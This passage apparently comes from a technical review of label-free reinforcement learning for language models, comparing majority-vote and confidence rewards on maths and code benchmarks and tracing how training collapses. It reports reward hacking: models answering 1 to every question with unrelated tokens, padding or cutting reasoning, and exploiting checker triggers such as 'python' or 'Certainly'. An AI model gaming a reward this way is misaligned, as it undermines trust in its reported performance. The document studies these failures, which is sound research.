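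The argument for sharpening rests on what He and colleagues call reward-confidence monotonicity, which means that a more probable response also gets a higher reward. Under the closed form, a full update multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by $e^{\Delta r / \beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. The more probable response therefore becomes even more probable relative to the other, and the process repeats. He and colleagues present this argument as a proof sketch for all rewards with a negative sign.

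How fast it happens depends on the reward. Take the model that answers 28 with probability 0.40 and 20 with probability 0.30, and spread the other 0.30 evenly over ten answers. With $\beta = 1$, one full update on the vote raises 28 to 0.64, but one on EMPO's graded reward raises it only to 0.46. The correct answer, 20, even rises slightly at first, to 0.31, because its reward is still above average. (GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so in practice the difference in speed would be smaller.)

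Self-certainty does not have the monotonicity property. Its value at each position does not depend on the token drawn there, so an improbable response can score as high as a probable one. He and colleagues acknowledge this and leave self-certainty for separate analysis, but they expect it to favour peaked distributions. It does not always do so. In the earlier four-token example, an even split between two tokens had a higher self-certainty than a clear preference for one.

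The same objection applies to some rewards that the proof sketch is supposed to cover. Entropy does not depend on the drawn token either, so two responses that differ only in their last token get the same entropy reward, even if one is far more probable. The argument also fails for mean log-probability when responses differ in length. In the padding example, the response with a total log-probability of −21 had a higher mean than the one with −20. The argument works for sequence probability and, at the level of final answers, for voting and EMPO. The shared formula shows that the other rewards are similar, but it does not prove that they all converge in the same way.

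### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. also looked for sharpening on individual problems. They picked 25 MATH-500 problems at random and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 100 epochs, with eight rollouts per update. The reward was mean log-probability. Throughout training, they recorded whether the greedy answer was correct and whether the highest-reward rollout was correct.

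Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct on only 3 of the 25 problems, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident while its answer stayed right or wrong. With so few problems, the 12% flip rate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 3% to 31%), but correction was uncommon.

The three exceptions fit the idea that the reward determines the direction. On the two problems the model learned to solve, its greedy answer was wrong at first, but its highest-reward rollout was usually right. On the problem it stopped solving, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong. Greedy decoding does not always produce the most likely response, let alone the most likely answer, so sharpening can still change the greedy answer.

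The experiment used a confidence reward instead of a vote, so it supports the general account more than it supports Theorem 1. It also had no comparison runs with rewards based on an answer key, so it does not show how many of the persistent errors such rewards would have fixed.

### Gains on problems with a wrong majority

Zuo and colleagues trained a model whose final accuracy was more than 20 points higher than that of its initial vote. Sharpening each problem's initial answer does not fully explain this gain. Part of it may come from sampling error in the initial vote, since a correct answer can be the most probable one and still lose among 16 rollouts. But sampling error cannot explain gains on problems where the model's most probable answer was initially wrong.

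The derivation cannot account for such gains because it assumes the model can change its answers to one problem without affecting any other, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. He and colleagues found that training on one problem with mostly wrong rewards could still correct the model's answer to another. Wilson and colleagues report that the vote's errors did not build up in a common direction during training. They also report that, for the first 15 steps, accuracy on the training problems stayed level with that of a run that used an answer key.

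## What happens to reward accuracy and benchmark scores as training goes on?

He et al. followed majority-vote training for much longer than fifteen steps, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO-17k, the set of about 17,000 contest problems on which SRT collapsed. Each step used 64 problems with eight rollouts each, so one pass through the set took about 270 steps. They also trained a second copy of the model on the same problems using the answer key.

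At first both copies improved, and the one trained on majority votes matched and sometimes beat the one trained with the answer key on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Later, the vote-trained copy's majority-vote reward kept rising while its reward accuracy and all three benchmark scores fell. Its next-token entropy also dropped faster than that of the copy trained with the answer key.

### A model that always answers 1

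Shafayat and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SRT. They used 16 problems per step, so a pass through DAPO took nearly 1,100 steps. Accuracy on held-out AIME and AMC problems peaked between steps 400 and 600 and then dropped, while a run trained with true answers kept improving. As accuracy dropped, the majority-vote reward suddenly jumped and the model's KL divergence from the base model rose sharply. On 12,000 easier problems from MATH, accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps.

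After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered 1 to every question. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight), it wrote "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. Its other responses were also unrelated tokens with a boxed 1. The CoVo paper describes nearly the same exploit, with 0 as the answer instead of 1.

In this state, every rollout gets a majority-vote reward of 1, while reward accuracy, label accuracy and true accuracy all equal the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

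Sharpening alone would not produce such responses, because it would preserve the reasoning behind the original majority answers. But the vote scores only the final answer, so once that answer no longer depends on the reasoning, it does not reward keeping the reasoning coherent.

Accuracy on all the held-out tests peaked at almost the same step, so a small labelled set is enough to choose when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues used 1% of DAPO for this, and accuracy on the other tests was close to its best at the chosen step. Choosing the stopping point this way requires labels, although the training itself used none.

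### How the five rewards fail

He and colleagues also compared the majority vote with four confidence rewards on the same model and problems, after tuning the settings for each. The majority vote and self-certainty declined most slowly. They kept a higher label accuracy than the others, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. With sequence probability, the responses became very short, while with negative entropy and mean log-probability, the model padded its responses with repeated text.

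The last three rewards failed because their formulas let the model raise its reward by changing the length of its responses. Averaging the log-probabilities would probably reduce sequence probability's preference for short responses, as He et al. suggest, but mean log-probability is one of the two rewards that ended in repetition. Voting avoids both problems for a while because it scores only the final answer, so it doesn't directly reward brevity or padding.

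Self-certainty was the most stable reward in these experiments, but it brought little improvement. Its results hardly changed with the number of rollouts or the size of the updates, and with a KL penalty it did not collapse, which is an exception to the paper's conclusion that collapse is inevitable. This stability is only weak evidence for the reward, because a model that learns little from a reward also has little opportunity to exploit it.

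### Settings that change the timing

A lower sampling temperature makes rollouts more alike, so an early majority becomes fixed sooner. With the majority vote, temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 made label accuracy unstable. A temperature of 1.2 delayed the decline but lowered the peak, and He and colleagues chose 1.0. Self-certainty also worked best at 1.0. At 1.2, the model's entropy stayed high, it never converged on answers, and its benchmark scores were lower.

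Majority-vote training collapsed sooner with more rollouts per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for the whole pass with eight or fewer. This is surprising because a larger vote has less sampling error. He and colleagues argue that a larger vote amplifies the majority more strongly, but the factor in their formula, $e^{1/\beta}$, does not depend on the number of rollouts.

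More rollouts may also speed up collapse because larger groups are less often unanimous, and a unanimous group produces no update. If a model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, a group of eight is unanimous 43% of the time and a group of 32 only 3% of the time, so the larger group keeps pushing the model towards complete agreement. This cannot be the whole explanation, because more rollouts also sped up collapse with the three less stable confidence rewards, whose scores rarely tie. Larger groups also give a less noisy estimate of the direction that raises the reward, which helps the model learn an exploit as well as a skill.

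The size of the mini-batch had the largest effect. After collecting rollouts for 64 problems, a trainer can make one update from all of them or split them into mini-batches and update after each. One update per step was the most stable. With a mini-batch of one problem, the model collapsed within 20 steps. He et al. attribute the collapse to outdated rewards. By the last mini-batch, the model has changed, but the votes still come from its earlier version. The number of updates may matter just as much. A mini-batch of one gives 64 updates per step, so 20 steps contain 1,280 updates, more than the default settings would make in four passes through the data.

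Finally, He and colleagues combined the most stable settings and trained for longer. The model still collapsed at around step 1,000, after nearly four passes through the data. They take this as a sign that the limit may be fundamental rather than an engineering problem. The run shows that tuning these settings did not prevent collapse for this model and dataset.

A comparison of four datasets is harder to interpret. Reward hacking was clear after one pass through either of the two largest (40,000 and 56,000 problems), but not after one pass through either of the two smallest (8,000 and 17,000). One pass through 56,000 problems takes seven times as many steps as one through 8,000, so the larger datasets may have led to reward hacking only because training on them lasted longer.

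### Scores at every twentieth step

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly the gains from confidence rewards disappear. Training used the 7,500 MATH training problems, with 128 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and a weak KL penalty. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500 with greedy decoding.

| Model | Reward | Step 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
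| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| | Negative entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | Collapsed | – | – |
| | Mean log-probability | 52.4 | Collapsed | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| | Negative entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| | Mean log-probability | 58.7 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
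| | Negative entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| | Mean log-probability | 59.1 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| | Negative entropy | 53.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 67.2 |
| | Mean log-probability | 53.2 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 66.5 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the results as a rise for about 20 steps followed by a decline, except in the specialised mathematics model, but the table shows more variation. Self-certainty lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from the start, while negative entropy left both Qwen3 models far above their initial scores after 80 steps. Self-certainty was the worst of the three rewards on these two models, although it was the most stable in He and colleagues' experiments.

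The results also depend on the benchmark. Between steps 0 and 80, training with negative entropy raised Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 score by almost 20 points but lowered its AIME 2025 score from 50.0% to 30.8%. (The AIME scores are all multiples of 1/26, so this is a drop from 13 correct answers to 8.) Much of the difference probably comes from the length limits, which were 3,072 tokens per response on MATH-500 and 20,480 on AIME. A model that reasons at length can run out of tokens on MATH-500, so shorter reasoning helps there. The AIME limit leaves enough room for longer reasoning, which the harder problems may need.

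Qwen2.5-3B's early gain with self-certainty came from learning to use the answer format. Before training, the model reached the right answer on 291 of 496 problems, but 31 of those answers earned no credit because they were in the wrong format. At step 20 it reached the right answer on 289, with only one in the wrong format, so its score rose even though it solved two fewer problems. At step 40 it solved 261. (The paper gives 235, but its breakdown shows that the totals for right and wrong answers are swapped.) Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which presumably had less to learn about the format, did not improve at all, and its MATH-500 score fell from 63.6% to 49.6% over 80 steps of training with self-certainty.

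### The loss of transitional words

To explain the later decline, Zhang and colleagues counted 14 "transitional words", including "but", "wait", "suppose", "check" and "alternatively". A model often uses these words to question a step or try another approach. They tend to appear where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain, so a reward for confidence discourages them. Over 80 steps of training with self-certainty as the reward, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.007 to 0.003 for Qwen2.5-3B.

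According to Zhang and colleagues, this helps at first because an underconfident model keeps rechecking an answer it has already found, but later the model becomes overconfident and doesn't check even when it should. In their example, a polynomial division problem, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, before training, but kept reconsidering how to write it until it ran out of tokens. At step 80 of training with negative entropy, it listed the correct terms, 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x, but added them up to −5x and gave the wrong answer without checking.

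The figures only partly support this account. In Qwen3-4B, the frequency of transitional words stayed between 0.042 and 0.044 from step 20 to step 80, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell by five points. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether restoring the words would restore accuracy, so the loss of these words could be a symptom of the decline rather than its cause. He and colleagues add that entropy alone poorly predicts which models collapse, since base models in their experiments started with higher entropy than fine-tuned versions but collapsed sooner.

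### Programs without reasoning

The experiments in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* extend these findings to programming. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 6,753 programming problems, with 64 problems per step, 16 rollouts per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. They compared four confidence rewards with RLVR based on test cases. (Their version of the top-two gap covers the whole response, while RLSF's covers only the final answer.)

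Responses averaged about 7,300 tokens at step 10. By step 100, the average had fallen to about 5,300 with test cases and to between 731 and 1,049 with the confidence rewards. With the confidence rewards, the model had largely stopped reasoning before it wrote its programs. A measure of how often it used reasoning words fell from 12.5 to between 4.2 and 5.3, and repetition increased at least 17-fold from a very low level.

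All four rewards are averages, so a shorter response does not automatically score higher, but cutting the parts where the model is least confident does raise the score. In a reasoning model, these are probably the passages where it compares approaches. He and colleagues' base model raised its average by padding its responses, but this model started close to the token limit and had little room to do so.

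The table shows percentage accuracy on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025. The last two columns show accuracy after another 40 steps of training with test cases, starting from the model at step 50 or step 105.

| Reward | Peak | End of run | Test cases from step 50 | Test cases from step 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2 (step 50) | 9.3 (step 200) | 15.1 | 12.0 |
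| Negative entropy | 16.6 (step 30) | 13.9 (step 160) | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Mean log-probability | 15.1 (step 50) | 13.9 (step 170) | 14.3 | 13.9 |
| Top-two gap | 15.0 (step 40) | 13.3 (step 150) | 14.6 | 14.2 |

Training with test cases from the beginning reached 15.4% at step 100. Negative entropy briefly scored higher, but none of the four rewards kept its early gains. Performance also fell in mathematics. With the top-two gap as the reward, pass@32 on AIME 2024 fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105. Over the same period, maj@32 rose from 76.7% to 80.0% in the model trained with test cases.

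Confidence kept growing as accuracy declined. Average self-certainty rose from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2, but only to 24.5 when test cases provided the reward. As in the self-certainty run described earlier, the other three rewards raised the model's confidence in both correct and incorrect programs.

In runs with 16 rollouts, described in an appendix, three of the rewards (all except self-certainty) increased response length to about 8,000 tokens or more, with almost no entropy. With eight or 12 rollouts, the same rewards led to short responses. The paper also reports short responses at step 100 for the 16-rollout settings and does not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the model first dropped its reasoning and later began to repeat itself, but the appendix describes the length only as increasing.

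### What early checkpoints are good for

Label-free training could still be useful as a first stage, before a trainer needs test cases. The restarts in the table test this idea. When restarted from step 50 of self-certainty training, the model reached nearly the same accuracy as one trained with test cases throughout. From steps 80 and 105, it reached only 12.5% and 12.0%. By then its rollouts were very similar, which left GRPO with few differences in reward to learn from.

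The main text extends this conclusion to all four rewards, but the appendix shows a smaller difference for the other three. With negative entropy, the late restart came within 0.3 points of the early one and was still improving. With mean log-probability, the late restart briefly reached 13.9% and then fell to 12.9%. An early checkpoint is therefore the safer choice. It reduces the number of test cases needed, but none of these restarts did better than training with test cases from the start.

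The paper's advice to use a high temperature and a moderate number of rollouts during a short first stage has weaker support. All four rewards ended with lower accuracy at a temperature of 1.2 than at 0.8, and only two had a higher peak at 1.2. These results differ from those of He and colleagues, in which a higher temperature delayed collapse for most confidence rewards. With self-certainty, the runs with fewer rollouts looked more stable, but they stopped after 70 or 80 steps, while the run with 16 rollouts continued to step 200.

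Updating three times on each batch of rollouts instead of once had a clearer effect. It raised final accuracy to 17.7% with test cases and looser clipping, but lowered it to 8.3% with negative entropy. The extra updates thus helped the model learn from a correct reward and sped up its collapse under an intrinsic one, much as small mini-batches did in He and colleagues' experiments.

### Larger models and random rewards

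The same comparison with other models sometimes included a random reward. When the distilled model could use up to 16,000 tokens, training with test cases reached 18.5% on the same LiveCodeBench problems, a random reward 15.2% and the best confidence reward 14.5%. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, test cases reached about 22%, the random reward 15.5% and the best confidence reward 17%. A confidence reward can therefore end up no better than a random one, even if it looked useful early in training.

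By contrast, training with self-certainty brought Qwen3-4B to 41.5%, compared with 34.6% for training with test cases, and the advantage lasted until the final step, 105. On newer LiveCodeBench problems the two were almost equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%. These results contradict the abstract's claim that collapse is inevitable, at least over one pass through the data. The gain might not have lasted with longer training, because entropy was falling towards zero in this model too. Zhang and colleagues had found that self-certainty lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on mathematics, so model size cannot be the only explanation.

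### Why small training sets hold out longer

The number of training problems also affects whether a model collapses. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO-17k, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems, using the majority vote as the reward. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the model trained on each problem 600 times in the smallest set but about once in the largest. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, reward accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward rose. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

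With 32 problems, the rollouts soon agreed on almost everything, but the ground-truth reward stayed high. He and colleagues suggest that the model adjusts its answers to these particular problems without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that its KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057 after 600 steps, about half the value for 512 problems. This fits their explanation, but collapse also moves a model away from its starting point, so the larger divergence could be a result of collapse rather than its cause.

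Shafayat and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, based on training a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon gave one consistent answer to almost every problem, and its accuracy remained high. Once all the rollouts for a problem agree, their rewards are equal and the vote provides no further training signal. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts disagree, so a behavior that produces agreement on all of them, such as always answering 1, may be easier to learn than a stable answer to each.

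If this is right, the number of unsettled problems matters more than the total. In another SRT run that supports this, Shafayat and colleagues trained for three passes on the easiest third of DAPO, still about 5,800 problems, without a collapse. The majority-vote reward rose quickly and leveled off at around 0.9, which left little disagreement to exploit. TTRL had also improved on the 500 problems of MATH-500 without collapsing. The boundary between 128 and 512 problems is therefore specific to one model and one difficult dataset.

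Training on a small set of problems can still produce a large gain before the reward nears its maximum. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows this for training with an answer key. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on just eight mathematics problems, took 302 steps to come within 1% of its maximum training reward, and by then its MATH-500 score had risen by 29.7 points. It never gained more than another 1.5 points after that. Because these rewards were correct, the experiment shows how much a model can learn from a few problems, but it doesn't test how reliable a majority vote on their answers would be. However, He and colleagues found that even training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong did not cause a collapse.

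Test-time training is a natural use for small sets, since test questions are often few and unlabelled. He and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and another on DAPO-17k, each using 40 problems per step. The first copy's majority-vote and ground-truth rewards both rose and then levelled off. Its scores improved on AMC and on AIME 2024, which it had not trained on. The copy trained on DAPO-17k improved and then declined as before.

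The protection was weaker with confidence rewards. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* trained the distilled model directly on 279 LiveCodeBench problems. Responses did not shorten sharply until around step 70, and with mean log-probability the model reached a pass@32 of about 80% on AIME 2024 at step 50. But performance still declined. Accuracy on the training problems fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty, though it held at about 14% with negative entropy. Rewarding the top-two gap led to severe repetition.

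The type of reward may explain why this small set only delayed the decline. Unlike votes, confidence scores almost never tie, so training keeps updating the model after it has settled on its answers, and the model can still raise its confidence by shortening or repeating its text.

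## Does reward accuracy predict benchmark performance?

How well reward accuracy predicts benchmark performance depends on the comparison. Within a single training run, reward accuracy and benchmark scores are closely linked but do not always move together. When the same model is trained on different rewards, the more accurate reward often does not lead to better scores. Across models, a measure based on reward accuracy has predicted which ones gain most from training with an answer key, but this was tested on only seven models.

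### The built-in correlation

With a majority-vote reward, label accuracy is the model's maj@k on its training problems. The training problems and the benchmarks are usually both contest mathematics, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the other, regardless of how much the rewards contributed. In test-time training, the model trains on the benchmark questions themselves.

Label accuracy and benchmark scores also depend only on the final answer. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority vote. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 g of water, the model correctly worked out that this takes 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Both measures count such responses as failures, even though the model can still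 do the calculation.

The link with reward accuracy is less direct. Suppose the majority answer is correct on half of the training problems, where 30% of rollouts are correct. On the other half, 20% of rollouts give the wrong answer that wins the vote, 10% give the correct answer, and the rest are spread across other wrong answers. Reward accuracy is 100% on the first half and 70% on the second, or 85% overall. The table shows the results if training makes every rollout give its problem's majority answer, and if the model instead ends up answering 1 to every problem, when 1 is correct for 2% of them.

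| State of the model | Label accuracy | Reward accuracy | Accuracy of rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 85% | 20% |
| Complete sharpening | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Sharpening more than doubles the model's accuracy while reward accuracy falls by 35 points. Sharpening alone cannot lower reward accuracy below the initial label accuracy, so a fall in reward accuracy is a warning sign only if it goes below that level.

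To find out whether accurate rewards cause better scores, researchers have to change the rewards while keeping the model and the problems the same.

### Masking the wrong labels

Reward accuracy and benchmark scores fell together in He and colleagues' long majority-vote run. That alone does not show that wrong rewards caused the drop in scores, because anything that makes a model worse at mathematics lowers both.

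*When Self-Belief Misleads* separates the two with an experiment on DAPO-17k. The researchers took Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and trained each in three ways: with the true answers, with majority votes among eight rollouts, and with majority votes but zero weight on every problem where the vote was wrong. Performance improved briefly and then deteriorated rapidly when all the votes were included, but remained stable when the wrong ones were masked. The same pattern appeared with Phi-4-mini-instruct and on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles.

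In the runs that collapsed, label accuracy declined steadily before performance dropped sharply. Someone with a few labelled training problems could have used the decline as an early warning.

Masking requires an answer key to identify the problems whose majority answer is wrong. On the remaining problems, the vote and the key give identical rewards, so the masked run is ordinary RLVR on whichever problems the model's majority currently gets right. Masking also removes the reward for always giving the same answer. If a model answered 1 to everything, only the problems whose answer is 1 would remain, and its unanimous rollouts on those would produce no update. The experiment thus shows that these collapses depended on wrong labels. It does not show that benchmark scores rise in proportion to label accuracy, because it only compares training with all of the wrong labels to training with none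 of them.

A variant in the same study multiplies each advantage by a factor that is 1 when the vote is correct and almost 0 when a wrong vote changes the advantages. This has practically the same effect as masking, and it matched training on the true answers for most models. That is surprisingly good, because the method discards every problem on which the correct answer is in the minority, which is where an answer key would correct the model most.

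Collapse can have causes other than wrong labels. Without a KL penalty, Phi-4-mini-instruct was sometimes unstable even when it trained on the true answers. Wrong labels also don't always ruin a model. When He and colleagues trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, label accuracy settled at zero while scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. Falling label accuracy is a good reason to stop a run on a large training set, but it is a weak indicator of performance on other problems when the training set is very small.

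### Training with a fixed share of wrong answers

Rahman and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels directly. For each model, they selected 2,048 problems that it solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. They then chose some of these problems at random, sampled 96 responses to each and replaced the true answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Training was otherwise ordinary GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. The problems covered mathematics, science and two graph puzzles of a kind rare in pretraining data.

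With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did about as well on the tests as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. Performance began to fall at 50% wrong labels for Llama models on mathematics and science, and for a Qwen model on the graph puzzles.

The training rewards may explain the difference. They were generally lower when more labels were wrong, as one would expect if wrong answers are harder to learn. But for Llama on mathematics, the reward curves were nearly identical across noise levels. The model learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones, which suggests memorisation.

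The noise has less effect than the percentages suggest. If the model solves a problem in 15 of 16 attempts, its most frequent wrong answer appears at most once, so there is at least a 60% chance that none of the eight rollouts gives that answer. All eight then get a reward of 0, and the wrong label has no effect. A wrong majority label, by contrast, always rewards at least one rollout.

Some of the supposedly wrong labels may also have been right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, including one led by Zhu that also built labels from a model's wrong answers. In that study, 16.4% of these labels turned out to be correct because the answer key was incomplete or the checker missed an equivalent form. Performance fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, with a loss of 9.0 points on MATH-500 when all of them were wrong. This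 disagrees with the near-plateau up to 70% for Qwen, although nine points is still a small loss for a reward that is meant to be wrong every time.

The biggest difference from label-free training is that these wrong labels stay fixed. If the model starts answering 0 to everything, a fixed label of 28 gives it no reward, whereas a vote would also become 0 and give it full reward. Rahman and colleagues also trained with live votes, and only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made lasting gains. On science questions, a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model improved for a while and collapsed after about 500 steps, although Qwen models had tolerated 70% wrong labels in that subject. The comparison is imperfect because their standard run lasted 496 updates, so the wrong-label runs may have ended at about the point where training with votes began to fail.

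### Correcting some of the votes

*When Self-Belief Misleads* reports a test with live votes. In one set of runs, the researchers used true answers as labels for a random 20% of problems and votes for the rest. If the vote is wrong on half the problems, this raises label accuracy from 50% to 60%. The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Votes only | Votes and 20% true answers | True answers only |
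|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 15.6 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 30.1 |

The extra true answers changed the average by about one point at most, and lowered it slightly on three of the four models. Yet the last column shows plenty of room for improvement. These scores are presumably from each run's best checkpoint, since the study aims to maximise that checkpoint's score and most of its runs with votes later collapsed. So they may not reflect a benefit that appears only later in training.

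The choice of labels to correct mattered more than the number corrected. All the selection methods the researchers compared chose only from wrong votes, so each could correct the same number of labels. But only selection by the Corrective Advantage Gap largely prevented collapse, so two runs can start with the same label accuracy and end very differently.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee large gains either, as the stable but modest results of self-certainty showed.

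### Random errors and exploitable errors

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the structure of reward errors matters more than their rate. They start from two rates. The false positive rate $\rho^+$ is the probability that a wrong response gets a reward of 1, and the false negative rate $\rho^-$ is the probability that a correct response gets 0. If errors depend on nothing except whether the response is correct, a correct response earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

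$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only the difference $J$ affects the direction of training. When $J$ is positive, training still moves the model towards correct responses, but more slowly. When $J$ is zero, training favours neither correct nor wrong responses, and when it is negative, training moves the model towards wrong ones.

This explains how a model can learn from very inaccurate rewards. Flipping 40% of rewards at random leaves $J$ small but positive, at 0.2. In a study led by Lv, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when none were. But $J$ doesn't fully predict the outcome. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with only 30% flipped, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4.

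A model can learn to trigger a checker's systematic errors, but not its random ones. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, accuracy ended at 0.6% when the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the trigger was opening with "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the model didn't gain enough from using it. A checker with a systematic error can look almost perfect before training if few responses contain the trigger.

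The distinction between random and systematic errors comes from this one controlled study, but Gupta and Joshi find similar behaviour with ordinary checkers. For example, one language model used as a judge tended to accept responses that began with generic reasoning phrases, and a model trained against it produced "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

Majority-vote errors are not random. $J$ is 1 on problems where the majority answer is correct. Where it is wrong, $\rho^-$ is 1 and $J$ equals $-\rho^+$, which is always negative. The overall effect of training on both kinds of problem depends partly on error coherence, the degree to which reward errors on different problems push the model in the same direction.

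Majority voting also rewards any answer that all the rollouts share, so a model can exploit it by giving the same answer to every problem. An untrained model doesn't do this yet, so the weakness shows up in reward accuracy only after the model has begun to exploit it.

### Accurate reward models can be poor teachers

Research on reward models supports the same conclusion. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that training can be slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

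Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) provide an experimental example in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Developers usually train one on solutions in which people have marked the mistakes, but Gadetsky and colleagues used no such marks. They inserted a plus or minus sign after each step and estimated where the first mistake was most likely to be from the probabilities that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model assigned to the signs. They scored several solutions together to make the estimates more reliable, then trained a separate scorer to find the most plausible positions. The scorer's scores are not intrinsic rewards, because they come from a different, larger model than the ones being trained with them.

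The scorer was far from accurate. ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a solution, and its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. The scorer's F1 ranged from 58.3% on easy school problems to 39.8% on olympiad problems. For comparison, the researchers trained a second scorer of the same design on the same solutions, but with the human marks. They then used both scorers to train Qwen models.

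| Model | Training reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Answer key | 70.0 | 26.0 | 33.5 |
| | Scorer with human marks | 74.7 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| | Scorer without marks | 73.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Answer key | 80.1 | 35.9 | 41.8 |
| | Scorer with human marks | Collapsed | – | – |
| | Scorer without marks | 82.9 | 37.9 | 42.1 |

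Rewards from the scorer without marks led to better results than rewards from the answer key on every benchmark, even though the scorer often misjudged where a solution went wrong. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because step scores contain more information than a single 0 or 1 for the final answer. The 14-billion-parameter model may also have passed some knowledge to the smaller ones.

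A test of accuracy on fixed responses would not have distinguished the two scorers, but they behaved very differently as training rewards. When each had to choose the best of eight answers from a Qwen mathematics model, the scorer without human marks was correct 60.1% of the time and the one with them 60.0%. With the human-marked scorer as the reward, the 7B model collapsed in fewer than 50 steps and the 1.5B model after several hundred, so the table shows the 1.5B model's scores from before its collapse. Both models completed training with the other scorer. Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained why that scorer was harder to exploit, and it did eventually fail with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

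### Comparing models by when they collapse

Reward accuracy alone can't predict which models will improve if the same share of wrong labels helps one model and harms another. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not improve on any of the tests when 70% of labels were wrong. The corresponding base model did improve with the same share of wrong labels, after further pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuning on 43,500 problems with full reasoning.

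He and colleagues therefore propose the Model Collapse Step, a measure based on how reward accuracy changes. They train a model with a majority-vote reward and record the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. By then, more than 99% of rollouts give either a wrong answer that won the vote or a correct answer that lost it, and almost no majority answer is correct. A later collapse is supposed to indicate a better model prior.

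Among seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those with a later collapse step improved more on AIME 2024 after one pass through DAPO-17k with the true answers. The collapse step also predicted this improvement better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 before training, a common estimate of how much a model could gain.

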